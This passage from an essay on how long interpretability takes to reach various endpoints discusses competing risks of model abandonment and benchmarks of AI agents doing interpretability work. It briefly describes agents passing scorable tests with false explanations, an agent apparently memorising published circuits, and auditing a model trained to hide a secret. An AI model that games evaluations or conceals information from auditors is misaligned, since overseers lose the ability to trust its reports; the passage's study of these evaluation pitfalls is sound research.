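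The lag for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is zero if being able to steer the model counts as understanding it. If researchers must also deduce the model's accuracy from its weights, the lag is more than 12 months and still growing, and nobody has managed this even for ARC's network with 432 weights. For GPT-2 small, the lag is at most 45 months if explaining one circuit in detail is enough, but more than 91 months if researchers must also explain everything else the model does.

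### Unmet, abandoned and impossible

Someone who says researchers will never understand a model might mean that they haven't yet, that they have stopped trying, or that it can't be done.

No one has yet given a whole-model account of GPT-2 small or met ARC's challenge on its 432-weight network. Anyone can still download both networks, so someone could still do either next year.

Researchers may also abandon a model because a newer one has replaced it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting on Claude Sonnet 5. An explanation of Sonnet 4.5 that took longer than nine months would have described an older model, which Anthropic had less reason to study. If only the developer has the weights, nobody else can continue the work after the developer stops.

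Statisticians call this kind of event a competing risk. Suppose that each month a model has a probability $p$ of meeting the endpoint and a probability $q$ of being abandoned instead. The probability that it ever meets the endpoint is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 2% and $q$ is 5%, this is only 29%. Treating the abandoned models as if they just hadn't met the criterion yet would wrongly suggest that all of them eventually would.

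Researchers can also abandon an endpoint instead of a model, as Google DeepMind's team did when it gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team was deciding where to put its effort, and it could reverse that decision.

An endpoint is impossible in principle if no amount of time would be enough to reach it. For example, the XOR network for which Méloux and colleagues found 45,702 explanations can never meet a requirement that only one explanation pass the tests, so its lag for that endpoint is infinite rather than censored. Showing that an endpoint is impossible takes a proof or an exhaustive search like theirs. GPT-2 small has gone 91 months without a whole-model account, but that doesn't show that one is impossible, especially since few people have tried to produce one.

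Whether an endpoint is impossible or just not yet met would matter to a regulator, because requiring an impossible endpoint before release would amount to a permanent ban, while requiring one not yet met could delay the model.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

People led the work behind all the completed lags in the table, but AI agents can now do some of this work. A speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code can search a model for a particular circuit on request, and that running the experiments is no longer the bottleneck. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a group of agents that discover and explain features.

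In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten agents find features. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language or tax filing, and had to search the 131,072 features in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represented it. The agents wrote their own test sentences and could see which features responded. The researchers then used texts and prompts the agent hadn't seen to compare its choice with a feature that experts had chosen.

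| What the score measures | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is among all those active on the concept | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates texts that express the concept from other texts | 93 | 99 |
| How much steering with it brings the concept into the model's answers | 31 | 58 |
| Average of the three for one agent | 66 | 86 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but much worse at finding one that controls the model's behaviour. They also sometimes misread their own results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that was more active on its English test sentence than on its Portuguese one. It did better with a possible "cat" feature, which it tested on phrases such as "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and rejected because the feature was responding to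 the letters. The agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with an index of general ability, so newer models may well do better. But the task is easier than most research because someone has already named the concept.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents circuits that others had already located and asked what each part does (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*). The 84 circuits came from small transformers built to follow known programs, so the researchers could check the answers. The best agent chose the correct role from five options for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. The agents' detailed descriptions of the parts were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

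The stronger agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. These circuits averaged two parts each, which makes them far simpler than most circuits in commercial models. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten parts of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

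Known answers matter here because agreement with published research can be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain six circuits that people had already described, including the indirect-object circuit. Its explanations looked competitive with the published ones. But the same language model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments. It appeared to have memorised at least one published circuit, and it could guess other answers from superficial cues.

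Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but on ordinary text the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need an expert's answer. If an agent says that two parts do the same job, one should be able to replace the other.

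### Checking results by running the code

Agents could also shorten the time between a first result and its confirmation. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were software problems such as missing packages, which delay confirmation but don't make a conclusion false.

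The reviewing agent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures they had identified, and 51 they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. The human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and the agent was faster. This evidence is limited because the human reviewers had co-written the paper and only one of them reviewed each project.

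AI systems have rapidly improved at a simpler version of this task, recomputing published results from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce about 20% of the results in a benchmark of published papers in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A second group would still need to run its own experiment to find out whether the same mechanism appears with different prompts or a different method.

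### Which endpoints agents could bring forward

Agents can speed up only part of a lag. Suppose a lag of 20 months consists of 4 months before anyone starts, 10 months of experiments, 2 months of checking and 4 months in which people study the result. If agents did the experiments and checking ten times as fast, the lag would fall to about 9 months, and no further speedup of those two stages could bring it below 8.

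| Endpoint | How researchers check it | What agents could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Performance preserved | A program measures the loss | Trying different ways to train the autoencoder |
| Causal scrubbing | A program measures the loss | Proposing and revising hypotheses |
| Faithful and complete circuits | A program ablates parts | Searching for circuits and for counterexamples |
| Share of behaviours explained | Partly by program, but the list of behaviours is a human choice | Describing very large numbers of features and circuits |
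| Performance deduced from weights | A program compares the estimate with sampling | Inventing a method, since none yet works beyond tiny trained networks |
| Prediction, editing and auditing | By outcomes, if someone knows the right answer | Running many investigations |

Automation would probably help most with coverage, because coverage requires so much repetitive work. A person would take about 250 working years to study all 30 million features in Haiku's largest transcoder, while a thousand agents working at the same speed, day and night, would take three weeks. But if one description in five were wrong, six million features would have false descriptions, and people would need a way to find them.

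Tests that a program can score are the easiest for agents to improve on, but also the easiest to pass with a false explanation. Suppose a false explanation has a 1% chance of passing a test. If a researcher tries five, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will pass. If an agent tries a thousand, at least one is almost certain to pass. The measured lag would then fall even though nobody understood the model any better. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping some inputs and interventions hidden until the agent has committed to one explanation.

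It is less clear whether agents will speed up audits that depend on a model's internals. Barez and colleagues report that current tools, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped interpretability agents. *Circuit Oracle*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports more encouraging results for agents that read attribution graphs to answer questions about a model. On three tasks, including extracting a secret from a model trained to hide it, these agents matched or beat methods that don't use the graphs. If these results carry over to other models, agents could shorten the lag for audits that use internals. Otherwise, agents may find more faults by testing behaviour alone, which would not help reach an endpoint that requires knowledge of the internals.

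An endpoint that requires human comprehension will be harder to reach sooner, because people have to take part in the test. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, writes that "interpretability without human empowerment is incomplete". He proposes a system that lets experts in other fields question a model, receive explanations in familiar terms, and order corrections. Agents could prepare the explanations, but researchers would still have to observe whether the experts made better decisions with them. Even this proposal doesn't require the experts to learn how the model works inside, so the measured lag could end long before anyone had a complete explanation.

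Automation may also shorten the time before a developer replaces a model. In the earlier example, a model had a 2% chance each month of meeting the endpoint and a 5% chance of being abandoned. If AI doubled both chances, the models that met the endpoint would meet it sooner, but they would still be only 29% of the total.
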